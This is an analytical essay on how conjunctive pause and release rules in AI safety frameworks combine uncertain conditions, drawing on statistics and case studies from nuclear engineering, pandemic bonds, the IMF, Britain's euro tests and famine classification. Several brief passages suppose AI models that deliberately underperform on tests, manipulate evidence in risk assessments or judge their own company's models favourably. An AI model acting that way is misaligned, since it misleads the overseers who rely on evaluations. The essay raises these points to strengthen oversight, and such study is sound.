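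The choice of method also matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Such an argument is usually a conjunction, since the main claim depends on several smaller ones. In an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), multiplying the probabilities of the smaller claims gave a confidence of 0.2 in the claim they supported. Adding up the doubts instead, which gives the lower Fréchet bound, gave a confidence of zero. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) allows multiplication only for independent claims and calls the sum of doubts sound, though often highly conservative. A developer that reports a single confidence figure should therefore explain how it combined the probabilities of the smaller claims.

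Some conditions tend not to hold at the same time. A developer is most likely to build a highly capable model when the whole field is advancing quickly, which is also when rivals are most likely to be close behind. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the developer will have such a model and a 40 percent chance that no rival soon will. If these were independent, the joint probability would be 24 percent. The bounds allow anything from 0 to 40 percent, and the true figure is probably in the lower part of that range.

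### Shared sources of error

The developer's mistakes may be connected too. Engineers look for such connections with common cause analysis, which *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) says safety standards often require. The paper's example is debris from a bursting aircraft engine, which can disable several components at once. Multiplying the components' separate failure rates would badly underestimate that danger.

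In AI safety, the common cause might be a flawed testing method, a team under pressure to finish, or a model that deliberately underperforms on every test. Anthropic also warns in its policy that highly capable models might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be good at manipulating evidence, so it calls for very high standards of evidence at that stage. A single deceptive model could make several safeguards look adequate at once.

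Suppose a shared flaw makes the same three conditions all look satisfied in one case out of ten, and the developer otherwise judges them correctly. The developer still recognises each failing condition 90 percent of the time, but when all three fail, the chance of a false trigger is 10 percent, a hundred times what it was with independent errors. If the flaw instead made every condition look unsatisfied one time in ten, the rule would fire 90 percent of the time when it should, up from 72.9 percent. Shared errors can therefore make a pause rule miss less often, but they are dangerous in a release rule, because the three checks the developer relies on may provide only as much protection as one.

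Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj measured how strong such a connection can be. In automated tasks where one AI agent handed its work to another, two copies of the same model both failed on 90 percent of the tasks on which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the connection, but choosing one from a different company made no clear further difference.

They also showed that a developer can narrow the Fréchet bounds without assuming independence by recording how often a system's components succeed together. For a four-stage system, four additional measurements raised the guaranteed minimum reliability from 25 to 41 percent. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence and trusting its margin of error, because if the model is wrong, more data narrows the margin around the wrong answer. Developers could record joint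 results for tests that they run on every model, but hardly for a judgement about rivals that they might make only once.

### Proof on every point

Statisticians have studied a procedure with the same structure. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) describes a buyer of upholstery fabric that must meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each property separately and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. Berger published the method in a journal in 1982, and it is now known as the intersection-union test.

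Suppose the buyer sets each test so that fabric below its standard passes at most 5 percent of the time. Berger proved that the overall risk of accepting unacceptable fabric is then also at most 5 percent. This is because unacceptable fabric falls below at least one standard, and the buyer accepts it only if it passes the test for that standard, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. The test results need not be independent, and using nine tests does not require making each one stricter.

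The risk is greatest when the fabric narrowly misses one standard and easily meets the rest. Fabric that misses several standards is easier to catch. If it misses two and the tests for them are independent, it passes both tests only 0.25 percent of the time, according to a calculation in *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021).

This protection also leads the buyer to reject good fabric. If good fabric passes each test 90 percent of the time and the tests are independent, it passes all nine only 39 percent of the time. Combining the results differently may not help, because Berger showed that under certain assumptions no other test in a broad class rejects good fabric less often for the same level of protection. To reject less good fabric, the buyer can take more measurements or accept more risk. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions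 the second option, relaxing the individual tests. But if the fabric fails on only one point, the test for that point is the buyer's only protection, so relaxing its error limit from 5 to 20 percent could raise the overall risk of accepting bad fabric to 20 percent.

A release rule fits this procedure well, with the safeguards in place of the nine standards. The developer can cap the risk of releasing a model that lacks one of the safeguards without knowing how the errors in its checks are related. In a pause rule, "accepting" means pausing, so the procedure caps the risk of a needless pause but not the risk of failing to pause when needed.

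A developer that wanted to limit missed pauses would have to reverse the burden of proof, presuming that the pause was warranted and carrying on only after showing that some condition failed. *Familial inference* (2022) describes tests of this type, called union-intersection tests, as the opposite of Berger's. Here the number of conditions matters, because each one gives the developer another chance to carry on by mistake. With three conditions tested at 5 percent each, the total risk could reach 15 percent. To keep it to 5 percent, the developer could test each condition at about 1.7 percent. Adding a condition to the pause rule would then require stricter evidence on all the others.

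### Repeated measurements and separate requirements

Developers can also reduce mistakes by measuring the same thing more than once. Suppose three independent tests measure whether a model can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, and each gives the right answer with probability *p*. A two-out-of-three vote is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is 97.2 percent when *p* is 90 percent. Nuclear plants use similar votes among sensors to decide whether to shut down a reactor.

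| Rule for three tests of one ability | Fires if the model has the ability | Fires if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| All three positive | 72.9% | 0.1% |
| At least two positive | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| At least one positive | 99.9% | 27.1% |

A majority vote makes no sense when the conditions are separate requirements. If a developer needs a model to resist jailbreaks, have secure weights and be free of dangerous goals, a two-out-of-three rule would let it release a model whose weights are easy to steal. If the developer judged each requirement with 90 percent accuracy, it would release 82.8 percent of models that fail exactly one requirement, compared with 8.1 percent if it required all three. Most of those releases would involve no misjudgement, because the two-out-of-three rule allows a model to fail one requirement.

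The two methods work well together if the developer uses a majority vote among tests to decide whether each requirement is met, and still requires all the requirements to be met. With three independent tests per requirement, a three-part rule fires 91.8 percent of the time when it should, up from 72.9 percent with one test each. When one requirement is not met, the chance of a false trigger falls from 8.1 to 2.6 percent.

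Those gains depend on the tests making errors independently. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether AI models behave like such voters. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent expected for equally accurate independent voters.

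Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6.

Newer and more accurate models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 92 percent of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time, but the majority was right only 93.3 percent of the time. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority was right 68 percent of the time, below the models'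 average of 71 percent.

These experiments involved models grading text. A laboratory trial, a panel of biologists and an automated test might share fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But the top three models alone were still slightly more accurate than the mixed panel, so the added variety did not make up for the weaker judges.

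Developers should be especially careful about using one model to grade another's tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models acting as judges marked wrong answers as right when they had made the same mistake, and some noticeably overrated models from their own company.

### How sure should a developer be before it pauses?

The right level of confidence depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a pause is warranted, *M* the cost of missing a warranted pause and *N* the cost of a needless one. Carrying on has an expected cost of *pM*, and pausing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*N*. Pausing is therefore the cheaper choice when:

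*p > N / (N + M)*

If a missed pause is nine times as bad as a needless one, the threshold for pausing is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, probability that a pause is needed. At that threshold, the developer should pause even though the pause will probably prove unnecessary.

Doctors know this as the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer devised for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating somebody who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating somebody who does not. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat suspected malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. Both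 choices follow from the principle in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss.

A rule might require a pause only when the developer is at least 90 percent confident of each of two conditions. By the Fréchet bounds, the probability that both hold is then at least 80 percent (0.9 + 0.9 − 1). The rule therefore never requires a pause at a lower joint probability, although in the example a pause is justified from 10 percent. If the developer is 95 percent confident of one condition and 50 percent confident of the other, the joint probability is at least 45 percent, but the rule does not require a pause.

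A threshold of 80 percent would be right if a needless pause were four times as bad as a missed one. If a missed pause were four times as bad as a needless one, the threshold would be 20 percent, and 60 percent confidence in each condition would guarantee a joint probability of at least 20 percent. A better rule would apply the threshold to the joint probability itself, so that strong evidence on one condition could make up for weaker evidence on another.

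For releases, 90 percent confidence in each condition can be too little. If wrongly releasing a model is nine times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the developer should be at least 90 percent sure that all the safeguards hold before releasing the model. To guarantee that, it needs 95 percent confidence in each safeguard if there are two, and almost 97 percent if there are three.

Nobody knows exactly how harmful a needless pause or a missed one would be, and people will disagree about it. Djulbegovic and colleagues add to the threshold formula a factor for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment, because two patients with the same prognosis can reasonably have different thresholds. A developer's threshold for pausing is likely to be higher than the public's, because the developer bears much of the cost of a needless pause while the public would bear most of the harm from a missed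 one.

The harm counted against a missed pause also includes only what pausing would have prevented, so it is legitimate to consider competitors. If a rival would have caused the same harm anyway in half of the cases, *M* falls from nine times *N* to four and a half times *N*, and the threshold rises from 10 to 18 percent, so the developer needs somewhat more evidence before it pauses. Under a conjunctive trigger, however, the presence of that rival can remove the duty to pause even if the danger is certain.

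Developers still have good reasons to set a high bar for a pause in some cases. If Anthropic is right that stopping alone would give a less careful developer the lead, a needless pause might do more harm than a missed one, and the threshold for pausing would then be above 50 percent. The same could be true of a halt that would be hard to reverse.

A developer may also need more evidence when the danger is rare. Suppose that 10 models in every 1,000 have a dangerous ability and that a test for it is 90 percent accurate. The test flags 9 of the dangerous models and 99 of the harmless ones, so a flagged model has only an 8.3 percent chance of being dangerous, just below the 10 percent threshold. If a second, independent test is also positive, the probability rises to 45 percent, and the developer should pause. Requiring two positive results is reasonable here because both tests check for the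 same ability and a single result is weak evidence.

Finally, the original threshold model applies when no further information is available. If another week of testing would settle the question, a developer could reasonably wait for the result before committing to months of delay, as long as it kept the model secure and out of use. Waiting is much harder to defend if the model is already doing the company's research, or if the developer answers each worrying result by ordering another test.

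## How have joint conditions fared in other fields?

Frontier AI safety frameworks date only from 2023, so there is little experience to check this arithmetic against. Nuclear engineers, insurers, lenders and governments have used joint conditions for longer. Some of their rules rely on measuring instruments or outside experts to establish whether the conditions hold, while others leave that judgment to people with a stake in the result.

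### Reactor shutdown

A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as coolant pressure, temperature and the flow of neutrons, and shuts the reactor down automatically when one of them reaches a set limit. Several separate channels, each a sensor with its own electronics, measure each quantity. Designers usually require two of three or two of four channels to agree before the system acts, according to *Reactor Protection System of PWR Design Analysis*.

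This arrangement guards against both needless and missed shutdowns. One faulty sensor would cause a needless shutdown if any single channel could stop the reactor, and one dead sensor could prevent a necessary shutdown if all the channels had to agree.

The reactor channels that vote together all measure the same thing, so their agreement serves as a check on that measurement. Designers generally let high pressure, high temperature or high neutron flux trigger a shutdown on its own, because any of these can be dangerous without the others.

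Engineers also decide in advance how a broken channel should count. In a common four-channel design, technicians can set a faulty channel to "tripped", which counts as a vote for shutdown, so any one of the other three can then stop the reactor. If they removed the channel from the vote instead, two of the remaining three would have to agree. Under Anthropic's duty to delay, by contrast, a lack of information about competitors counts against delaying.

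A badly chosen default can be dangerous. Tyrväinen (2022), of the Finnish research institute VTT, analysed a digital design in which detected failures did more damage than undetected ones. A detected failure could produce a false "off" signal that disabled a safety function, while an undetected one left the backup system in control. Tyrväinen notes that this result depends on how the designers define the voting logic and which signals they prioritise.

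Voting does little good if a common cause disables all the channels at once. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, engineers mostly attributed such failures in older analogue equipment to slow processes such as corrosion and wear. Software made the problem harder, because four channels that run the same program also contain the same bugs. A report for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, therefore set out a method for finding points in a computer-based design where a shared failure could occur.

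The IAEA acknowledges that experts still debate how to demonstrate that a digital system has no such points. Many plants add a backup rather than rely on that demonstration alone. The backup, which the IAEA calls a diverse actuation system, works differently from the main protection system and so is less likely to share its faults. Operators can also shut down the reactor by hand.

### Pandemic bonds

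The World Bank tried to make emergency aid nearly as automatic. Money had arrived slowly during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so the Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, a fund for the world's poorest countries. In its launch announcement, *First-ever insurance and pandemic bonds will save lives and protect economies* (2016), the Bank promised that publicly available data on an outbreak's size, severity and spread would determine when the insurance paid.

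Investors supplied most of the cover by buying bonds in 2017. They earned interest for taking the risk, and if an outbreak met the conditions, they lost some or all of their money to the countries affected. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- the running total of cases had reached at least 250;
- at least 250 people had died in countries eligible for the Bank's loans;
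- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- more than 20 percent of the cases were confirmed;
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths;
- cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially.

The Bank chose the triggers with the World Health Organization (WHO), using data from past outbreaks. AIR Worldwide, an outside company that models catastrophes, then calculated from WHO figures whether an outbreak met them. Neither the investors who stood to lose money nor the governments that stood to receive it had a say in that calculation.

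An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people by the time it ended in 2020. The bonds paid nothing because their terms for Ebola also required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a handful of infected people had crossed into Uganda. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds were bound to fail in such an outbreak, because money does the most good early and the triggers could be met only after deaths had mounted.

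The Bank said that the insurance covered large outbreaks that crossed borders, and that the facility had a separate cash fund for other emergencies. A steering committee could release this money without waiting for the bond conditions to be met. The fund provided $11.4 million for a smaller Ebola outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the large one in 2019.

The calculation was correct, and the outbreak failed a condition that had little to do with how badly Congo needed help. The response was meant to contain the disease within Congo, but doing so made a payout less likely. The condition suited investors, who had agreed to insure against a pandemic and not a national epidemic, but a rule that suits the people paying for it can still miss the kind of emergency that led to its creation.

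COVID-19 first satisfied the growth condition on 31 March 2020, two months after the WHO had declared an international emergency. The 12-week wait was counted from 31 December 2019, when China reported the first cluster of cases, so it alone ruled out a payout until late March. AIR also needed the following week's data to calculate growth, so its report was dated 16 April. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and they had received all of it by the end of September.

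That was the most the insurance could pay for a coronavirus, although its total cover was $425 million. The cover came in two classes. For a coronavirus, the insurance could pay all $150 million of the riskier class but only a sixth of the $275 million in the other.

The Bank defends the timing by noting that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 percent of the world's total, when the conditions were met. This supports its claim that the money came early in their epidemics, though countries that test few people also report few cases. The insurance returned more than the $107.2 million donors had paid in premiums, but one payout is too little evidence to judge whether the triggers were well chosen. The Bank did not renew the insurance when the bonds matured in July 2020 and closed the facility in April 2021.

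### The IMF's four criteria

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that cannot meet their payments abroad, and each country has a normal borrowing limit. Since 2002, a country that wants more has had to meet four criteria. IMF staff assess them while negotiating the loan, and a board representing member governments decides. Schadler (2016), in *Living with Rules*, a paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, gives the criteria as they stood at the end of 2009:

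- the country needs more than the normal limits allow;
- a rigorous analysis shows a high probability that its public debt is sustainable in the medium term;
- it has prospects of borrowing from private markets again while it still owes the IMF money;
- its economic programme has a reasonably strong prospect of success, which includes the government's political ability to carry it out.

The IMF had handled the crises of the 1990s with much more discretion. In 2002 its staff warned that this discretion exposed it to pressure to lend even when a programme would probably fail. Under the new rules, a country that did not meet the debt criterion usually had to restructure its debt first, meaning its private creditors had to accept smaller or later repayments. The IMF also wanted those creditors to know in advance that it would not always rescue them.

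During these discussions, a few directors proposed a further criterion, that the crisis should also threaten other countries. This would have made large loans rarer. Many others objected that it would favour large countries, whose crises spread more easily, and the IMF left it out.

The idea returned in 2010, this time as an exemption. Greece had a large debt payment due in mid-May, and the IMF had formally joined the rescue only in mid-April. Its staff disagreed about whether Greece could ever repay, and they compromised on the position that the debt was sustainable, but not with a high probability. Schadler doubts that many of the staff involved believed this. Under that position, Greece failed the debt criterion. Leading European officials firmly opposed a restructuring, and the IMF's management was eager to take part in the rescue.

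The IMF's lawyers held that the board had no authority to make an exception for one country, so management proposed a permanent change to the rule. Write A, B, C and D for the four criteria, and E for the exemption, which applied if the debt outlook was too uncertain to establish B and there was a high risk of the crisis spreading internationally. The rule went from *lend only if A and B and C and D* to:

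*lend only if A, and either B or E, and C, and D.*

The proposal took up three sentences in the staff's report on the Greek loan. The directors interviewed for the evaluation did not recall any warning of it. The board could not vote on it separately from the loan, and nobody voted against. One director later said he had felt "cornered". Schadler found no evidence that government officials were directly involved in the decision to amend the rule, and many of those interviewed barely knew the criteria existed. But European opposition to a restructuring had left the IMF with few other ways to lend.

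The exemption covered only the debt criterion, and Greece still had to meet the other three. Staff assumed that private lenders would return by mid-2012 because they expected Greek debt to peak that year, at about 150 percent of national income. They forecast a fall to 120 percent by 2020, but debt reached 177 percent in 2014, even after a restructuring in 2012. Schadler accepts that big forecasting errors are common in crises and do not by themselves discredit a judgement. She objects that the staff tested their forecast against only mild shocks, gave almost no argument for expecting private lenders to return, and never compared the dangers of a rescue with those of an orderly restructuring.

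The rush in May 2010 explains some of this, but not what followed. Staff waited 18 months before substantially revising their growth forecasts. They invoked the exemption again in 2012, after Greece and its creditors had agreed to the restructuring that the exemption was supposed to avoid. The board also applied the exemption to loans for Ireland and Portugal, and did not discuss it as a policy for three years.

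Schadler had publicly questioned the Greek rescue in 2010, so she was not a neutral judge, but the IMF itself was nearly as critical. When it removed the exemption in January 2016, it explained that the clause had not reliably limited contagion, had delayed the return to sustainable debt, and had weakened the safeguards for the IMF's own money (IMF 2016). Some people still argue that avoiding a restructuring in 2010 saved the euro area from intolerable stress. Schadler takes no side on this.

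The IMF now places a country's debt in one of three zones rather than simply restoring the old rule. If the debt is clearly sustainable, the IMF can lend without any restructuring. If it is clearly unsustainable, a prompt restructuring must come first. In the grey zone, the IMF can lend if other creditors also provide financing that improves the outlook for the debt and protects the IMF's resources, which may involve private creditors waiting longer for repayment. In rare cases where even this delay would spread the crisis uncontrollably, the IMF can lend without it if other governments offer sufficiently generous terms. The new system allows for more uncertainty than a single threshold, but IMF staff must now judge which zone a country is in.

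*The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (2024), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examined the policy's record over 38 loan arrangements. Its *Main Findings* describe a widespread criticism that staff had to "reverse engineer" their assessments, starting from the decision to lend and working back to the criteria. The office found no direct evidence of this, but it did find that professional incentives might have biased staff towards going ahead, and that forecasts in these programmes were more over-optimistic than in ordinary ones. Once a loan had begun, staff rarely changed their assessments of the criteria.

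About a third of the programmes succeeded, a similar share to that among ordinary loans. The criteria may still have helped, since countries that need exceptionally large loans may already be in deeper trouble, and the 38 exclude any loans that the criteria prevented. Sbrancia, Ari and Yackovlev (2025), in *Management Implementation Plan for the IEO Evaluation*, an official IMF response, say that the criteria had been a useful guardrail in such cases, but concede that it may not be feasible to work out what would have happened without them.

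The evaluation also identified a less visible way around the criteria. When the IMF raised its normal lending limits in 2022 and 2023, some countries no longer needed exceptional access, so the four criteria did not apply to them. There may have been good reasons for the higher limits, but the effect on those loans was the same as dropping the criteria.

People who accept the evaluation disagree about the remedy. The Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, treats the findings as proof that politics shaped how the IMF applied its policy (*New Independent Evaluation Office findings expose political pressures and over-optimism*, 2025). The evaluators suggested an escape clause that would let the board approve a loan for strategic reasons while openly admitting that the country had failed a criterion. Most directors were willing to consider this, but many worried that it would stigmatise the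 borrower or favour some countries. In *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (2025), Hagan, once the IMF's chief lawyer, instead wants a hard limit on the size of loans in the grey zone. In October 2025 the IMF was still planning a full review of the policy, its first since 2004.

### Britain's five tests for joining the euro

Gordon Brown set out five economic tests for joining the euro in February 1997, shortly before he became Britain's finance minister. Dave Ramsden, a Treasury official who worked on the assessments, gives the questions in a lecture ten years after the final decision. In shortened form, Ramsden, in *The Euro*, lists them as:

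- **convergence:** could Britain live comfortably with the euro area's interest rates for good?
- **flexibility:** could its economy adjust if problems arose?
- **investment:** would joining encourage firms to make long-term investments in Britain?
- **financial services:** how would joining affect the City of London?
- **jobs:** would joining bring growth, stability and a lasting rise in employment?

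The government required the tests to show a "clear and unambiguous" case for joining. In his 1997 statement, reproduced by the CVCE, Brown promised that even if the tests were met, the public would have the final say in a referendum. The Treasury, which Brown headed, carried out the assessment and found in October 1997 that Britain passed one test and failed four. According to Prospect, this settled the matter for the rest of that parliament.

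The Treasury's second assessment came out on 9 June 2003. Brown told Parliament that Britain met only the financial services test (Hansard, 2003). It still failed on convergence and flexibility, and it would pass the tests for investment and jobs once it passed those two. The five conditions therefore had roughly the blocking power of two.

Brown illustrated the problem with a rise of one percentage point in British inflation. If Britain kept the pound, its interest rates would tend to rise by about 1.5 points, which would raise the real (inflation-adjusted) cost of borrowing and cool the economy. If Britain joined the euro, it would account for only a fifth of the euro area's economy, so the common interest rate would rise by about a third of a point. The real cost of borrowing in Britain would then fall when it needed to rise. Britain's volatile housing market made such a rise in inflation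 more likely.

The Treasury supported this with 18 published studies, consulted more than 50 outside economists, and at one point had 25 people working on the project full time. *Assessing the Assessment*, a critical review, calls the work's breadth and depth impressive by any standard. It also identifies gaps, but says that filling them would not necessarily have changed the conclusion.

Many people nevertheless doubted that the decision rested on the tests. Michael Howard, the opposition's spokesman on economic policy, told The Independent that the announcement was a "political fix" to hide divisions between Brown and the prime minister, Tony Blair. The Centre for European Reform (2003), a think tank, reported that few people believed the studies were the main reason for the decision, and noted that economic data are rarely "clear and unambiguous". According to *Five economic tests* in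 the Penguin Companion to European Union, the tests were designed to make joining the euro much harder, although Blair wanted to move towards membership.

Ed Balls, Brown's chief economic adviser, defended the tests in *Why The Five Economic Tests?* (2003) as protection against the familiar mistake of politicians making major decisions with too little attention to the economics. Ramsden also rejects the popular story that Brown and Balls invented the tests in the back of a New York taxi. He traces them to research on which economies can share a currency and to a pamphlet Balls wrote in 1992.

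Some of Ramsden's recollections support the sceptics, however. He describes the tests as part of the Treasury's growing control over the decision, and recalls that officials could put off questions about timing by saying that the assessment had to wait for preliminary work. On 31 March 2003, Ramsden submitted to Brown the finding that Britain had failed the tests, and presented it to Blair the next day. The rest of the Cabinet did not receive the assessment until 29 May, according to a written answer in Hansard (2003).

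The evidence suggests that the analysis was serious, but that the decision depended largely on the choice of standard and of judge. The case for joining could hardly be unambiguous when economists disagreed, and any doubt counted as a reason to stay out. Later events may have proved the decision right, as Ramsden argues, but that doesn't show that the tests were responsible for the good outcome.

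A bias towards staying out was easier to justify because Brown regarded joining the euro as irreversible. By waiting, Britain would forgo potential gains that he estimated at up to £3 billion a year, but it could still join later. Brown also used the failed tests to set a programme of work, with reviews of housing supply and mortgages and a new measure for the inflation target, but Britain never joined.

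### Classifying a famine

Analysts who classify famines have fixed thresholds, but often cannot collect the data to apply them. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, aid organisations and other bodies, grades hunger in five phases. The worst is famine, which has three thresholds:

- at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 percent of young children suffer from acute malnutrition, judged by their weight for their height;
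- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In an area of 500,000 people, the last threshold means 100 such deaths a day. Establishing this takes surveys, but famines often occur in wars, where fighting or the authorities may keep surveyors out. If the IPC treated every missing figure as an unmet threshold, a government or armed group could prevent a famine finding by blocking the survey. Its rules therefore allow analysts to classify a famine on "reasonable evidence". They need direct evidence that conditions have passed two of the thresholds, and must judge from other information that conditions have probably passed the third.

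The IPC used this provision in August 2025, when it announced a famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City. Analysts lacked surveys of children's weight and height, so they relied on the circumference of the upper arm, which a health worker can measure with a tape. The threshold for this measure is acute malnutrition in 15 percent of children. Systems for recording deaths had largely broken down, and the IPC's review committee inferred that mortality had passed its threshold too.

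Israel's government rejected the finding and accused the IPC of halving the malnutrition threshold to suit the case, disregarding the death rate and using unreliable data. The IPC replied that its standards already included the arm measurement and its lower threshold. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the measures do not identify the same children as malnourished. An alternative that analysts fix beforehand is much easier to defend than one they choose after seeing the results, but the estimate of deaths still rested on judgement.

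Even an undisputed classification obliges nobody to send food or to let it through.

### What AI developers can learn from these cases

| Case | Conditions | Who judged them | What happened | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | Enough channels agree that a quantity has reached its limit | Instruments | Automatic shutdown | Software brought new shared faults, and plants added different backups |
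| Pandemic bonds | Cases, deaths, time, confirmation, spread, growth | Outside company, using WHO data | Nothing for Ebola in Congo; $195.84 million for COVID-19 | World Bank let the insurance lapse |
| Large IMF loans | Need, sustainable debt, market access, workable programme | IMF staff and board | IMF added an exemption to lend to Greece | IMF removed the exemption and created a grey zone |
| Joining the euro | Five economic tests | Treasury | Britain failed in 1997 and 2003 | Economic reforms; Britain stayed out |
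| Famine | Lack of food, malnutrition, deaths | IPC analysts and review committee | Finding for Gaza in 2025 with an alternative measure | Israel and the IPC disputed the method |

Only the reactor rule triggers a stop. An unmet condition in the euro tests kept Britain out of the euro, which was the cautious course. The bonds, however, paid nothing while a condition was unmet, even as people in Congo were dying. A developer's pause rule resembles the bonds in that the danger may grow while a condition is unmet. The euro tests are therefore a reasonable model for deciding when to release weights, but a poor one for deciding when to pause.

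It also matters who takes the measurements. Critics of the bonds attacked their terms, while critics of the IMF and the Treasury questioned whether the assessments were honest. AI developers mostly assess their own models, so they can expect people to question their honesty even when they act in good faith. Their assessments may also be biased even if nobody rigs them. The IMF evaluation found signs of bias but did not find that anybody had rigged an assessment, and a developer's staff also have professional reasons to want a project to go ahead.

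Reactor engineers and the IPC decided beforehand what missing information would mean. Developers can do this for their own models, as OpenAI sometimes has. Doing it for competitors would be harder. If a developer had to assume that no rival was close whenever it lacked information, it might pause repeatedly while secretive rivals moved ahead, a problem that reactor operators and famine analysts don't face.

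The Greek case shows that an institution can override a binding rule within weeks when the rule blocks something it badly wants to do. A company's voluntary policy has less protection, since its leaders can usually change it without any government's consent. The IMF also had an evaluation office that could interview participants and read internal memoranda years later, whereas AI developers have no comparable public body to reconstruct their decisions.

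The comparison is weakest on measurement. Coolant pressure has agreed units, and technicians can feed a test signal into a channel to check that it trips at the right point. Health workers everywhere can measure a child's arm with the same tape. No such agreement exists about when AI has accelerated research enough to be dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds, so two careful assessors could reach different answers about the same model.

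Developers also lack repeated trials. Evaluators could compare the IMF's forecasts with outcomes across 38 loan arrangements, and they found the forecasts too optimistic. The World Bank could use data from past outbreaks when it chose its triggers. A developer may cross the threshold for automated research only once, and its experience with earlier models may be a poor guide to the model that crosses it. An accuracy of 90 percent per condition is a useful assumption for a calculation, but nobody has measured how often a developer is right that a rival is close or that its own safeguards are adequate.

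Finally, a model might deliberately underperform on a test, whereas the temperature of a reactor's coolant does not depend on whether someone is measuring it. In this respect AI is more like famine classification, where a warring party can keep surveyors out. The IPC could fix its alternative threshold in advance because nutritionists had measured many children both ways and knew roughly how the results compared. To do the same for a dangerous ability, AI evaluators would need models already shown to have it, to check whether the substitute test detects it. For the most serious thresholds, they have few such models or none.

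## Can a developer reason its way around its own trigger?

A developer can avoid a stop without lying. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

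Another developer that has promised to pause once the pace of progress doubles might get the same estimate. Its staff mean to keep the promise but would much rather not pause. They could talk themselves out of it in at least four ways.

A developer could read the condition narrowly, taking "double" to mean 2.0, so that 1.9 falls short. It could also count only released models. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

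A developer could demand more evidence because it dislikes the answer. It could argue that benchmarks are imperfect and that it should wait for another quarter's results, though an estimate of 1.2 from the same benchmarks would probably have satisfied it. It can be right to ask for strong evidence before a costly step, but the threshold formula sets the standard of evidence before anyone knows the result, based on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

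The developer could redefine the threshold by arguing that the earlier period was unusually slow and that a fairer baseline would bring the figure down to 1.6. That argument might be true, which makes redefinition the hardest of these moves to tell apart from honest learning.

Finally, they could treat "not proven" as "not met". The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody has proved either that progress has doubled or that it hasn't. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof.

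Each condition added to a pause rule gives staff another chance to reason their way out of pausing, and they need to succeed only once. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they talk themselves out of any one condition that really holds. Anthropic's clause for when it is in the lead has six conditions, so staff would miss 47 percent of the pauses they should make if the chances are independent. The true share may be higher, because people looking for a reason not to pause will focus on the condition with the weakest evidence, which will often be the one about competitors.

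A release rule is harder to reason around. A developer that wants to release a model has to explain away every unmet condition, so one convenient argument is not enough if two are unmet.

### Experiments on convenient conclusions

Psychologists and economists have observed several of these habits in the laboratory. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Ditto and Lopez (1992) gave students a saliva test for a made-up enzyme deficiency. The students dipped a strip of paper, watched for a change of colour, and decided when the test was finished. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. One group believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and the other that it meant they had the deficiency.

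Students who got bad news waited about half a minute longer before accepting the result. About half of them retested themselves in some way, compared with about a fifth of the others, and they rated the test as less accurate. Retesting after bad news is reasonable, but the problem is that the students who got good news from the same useless strip saw little reason to check it.

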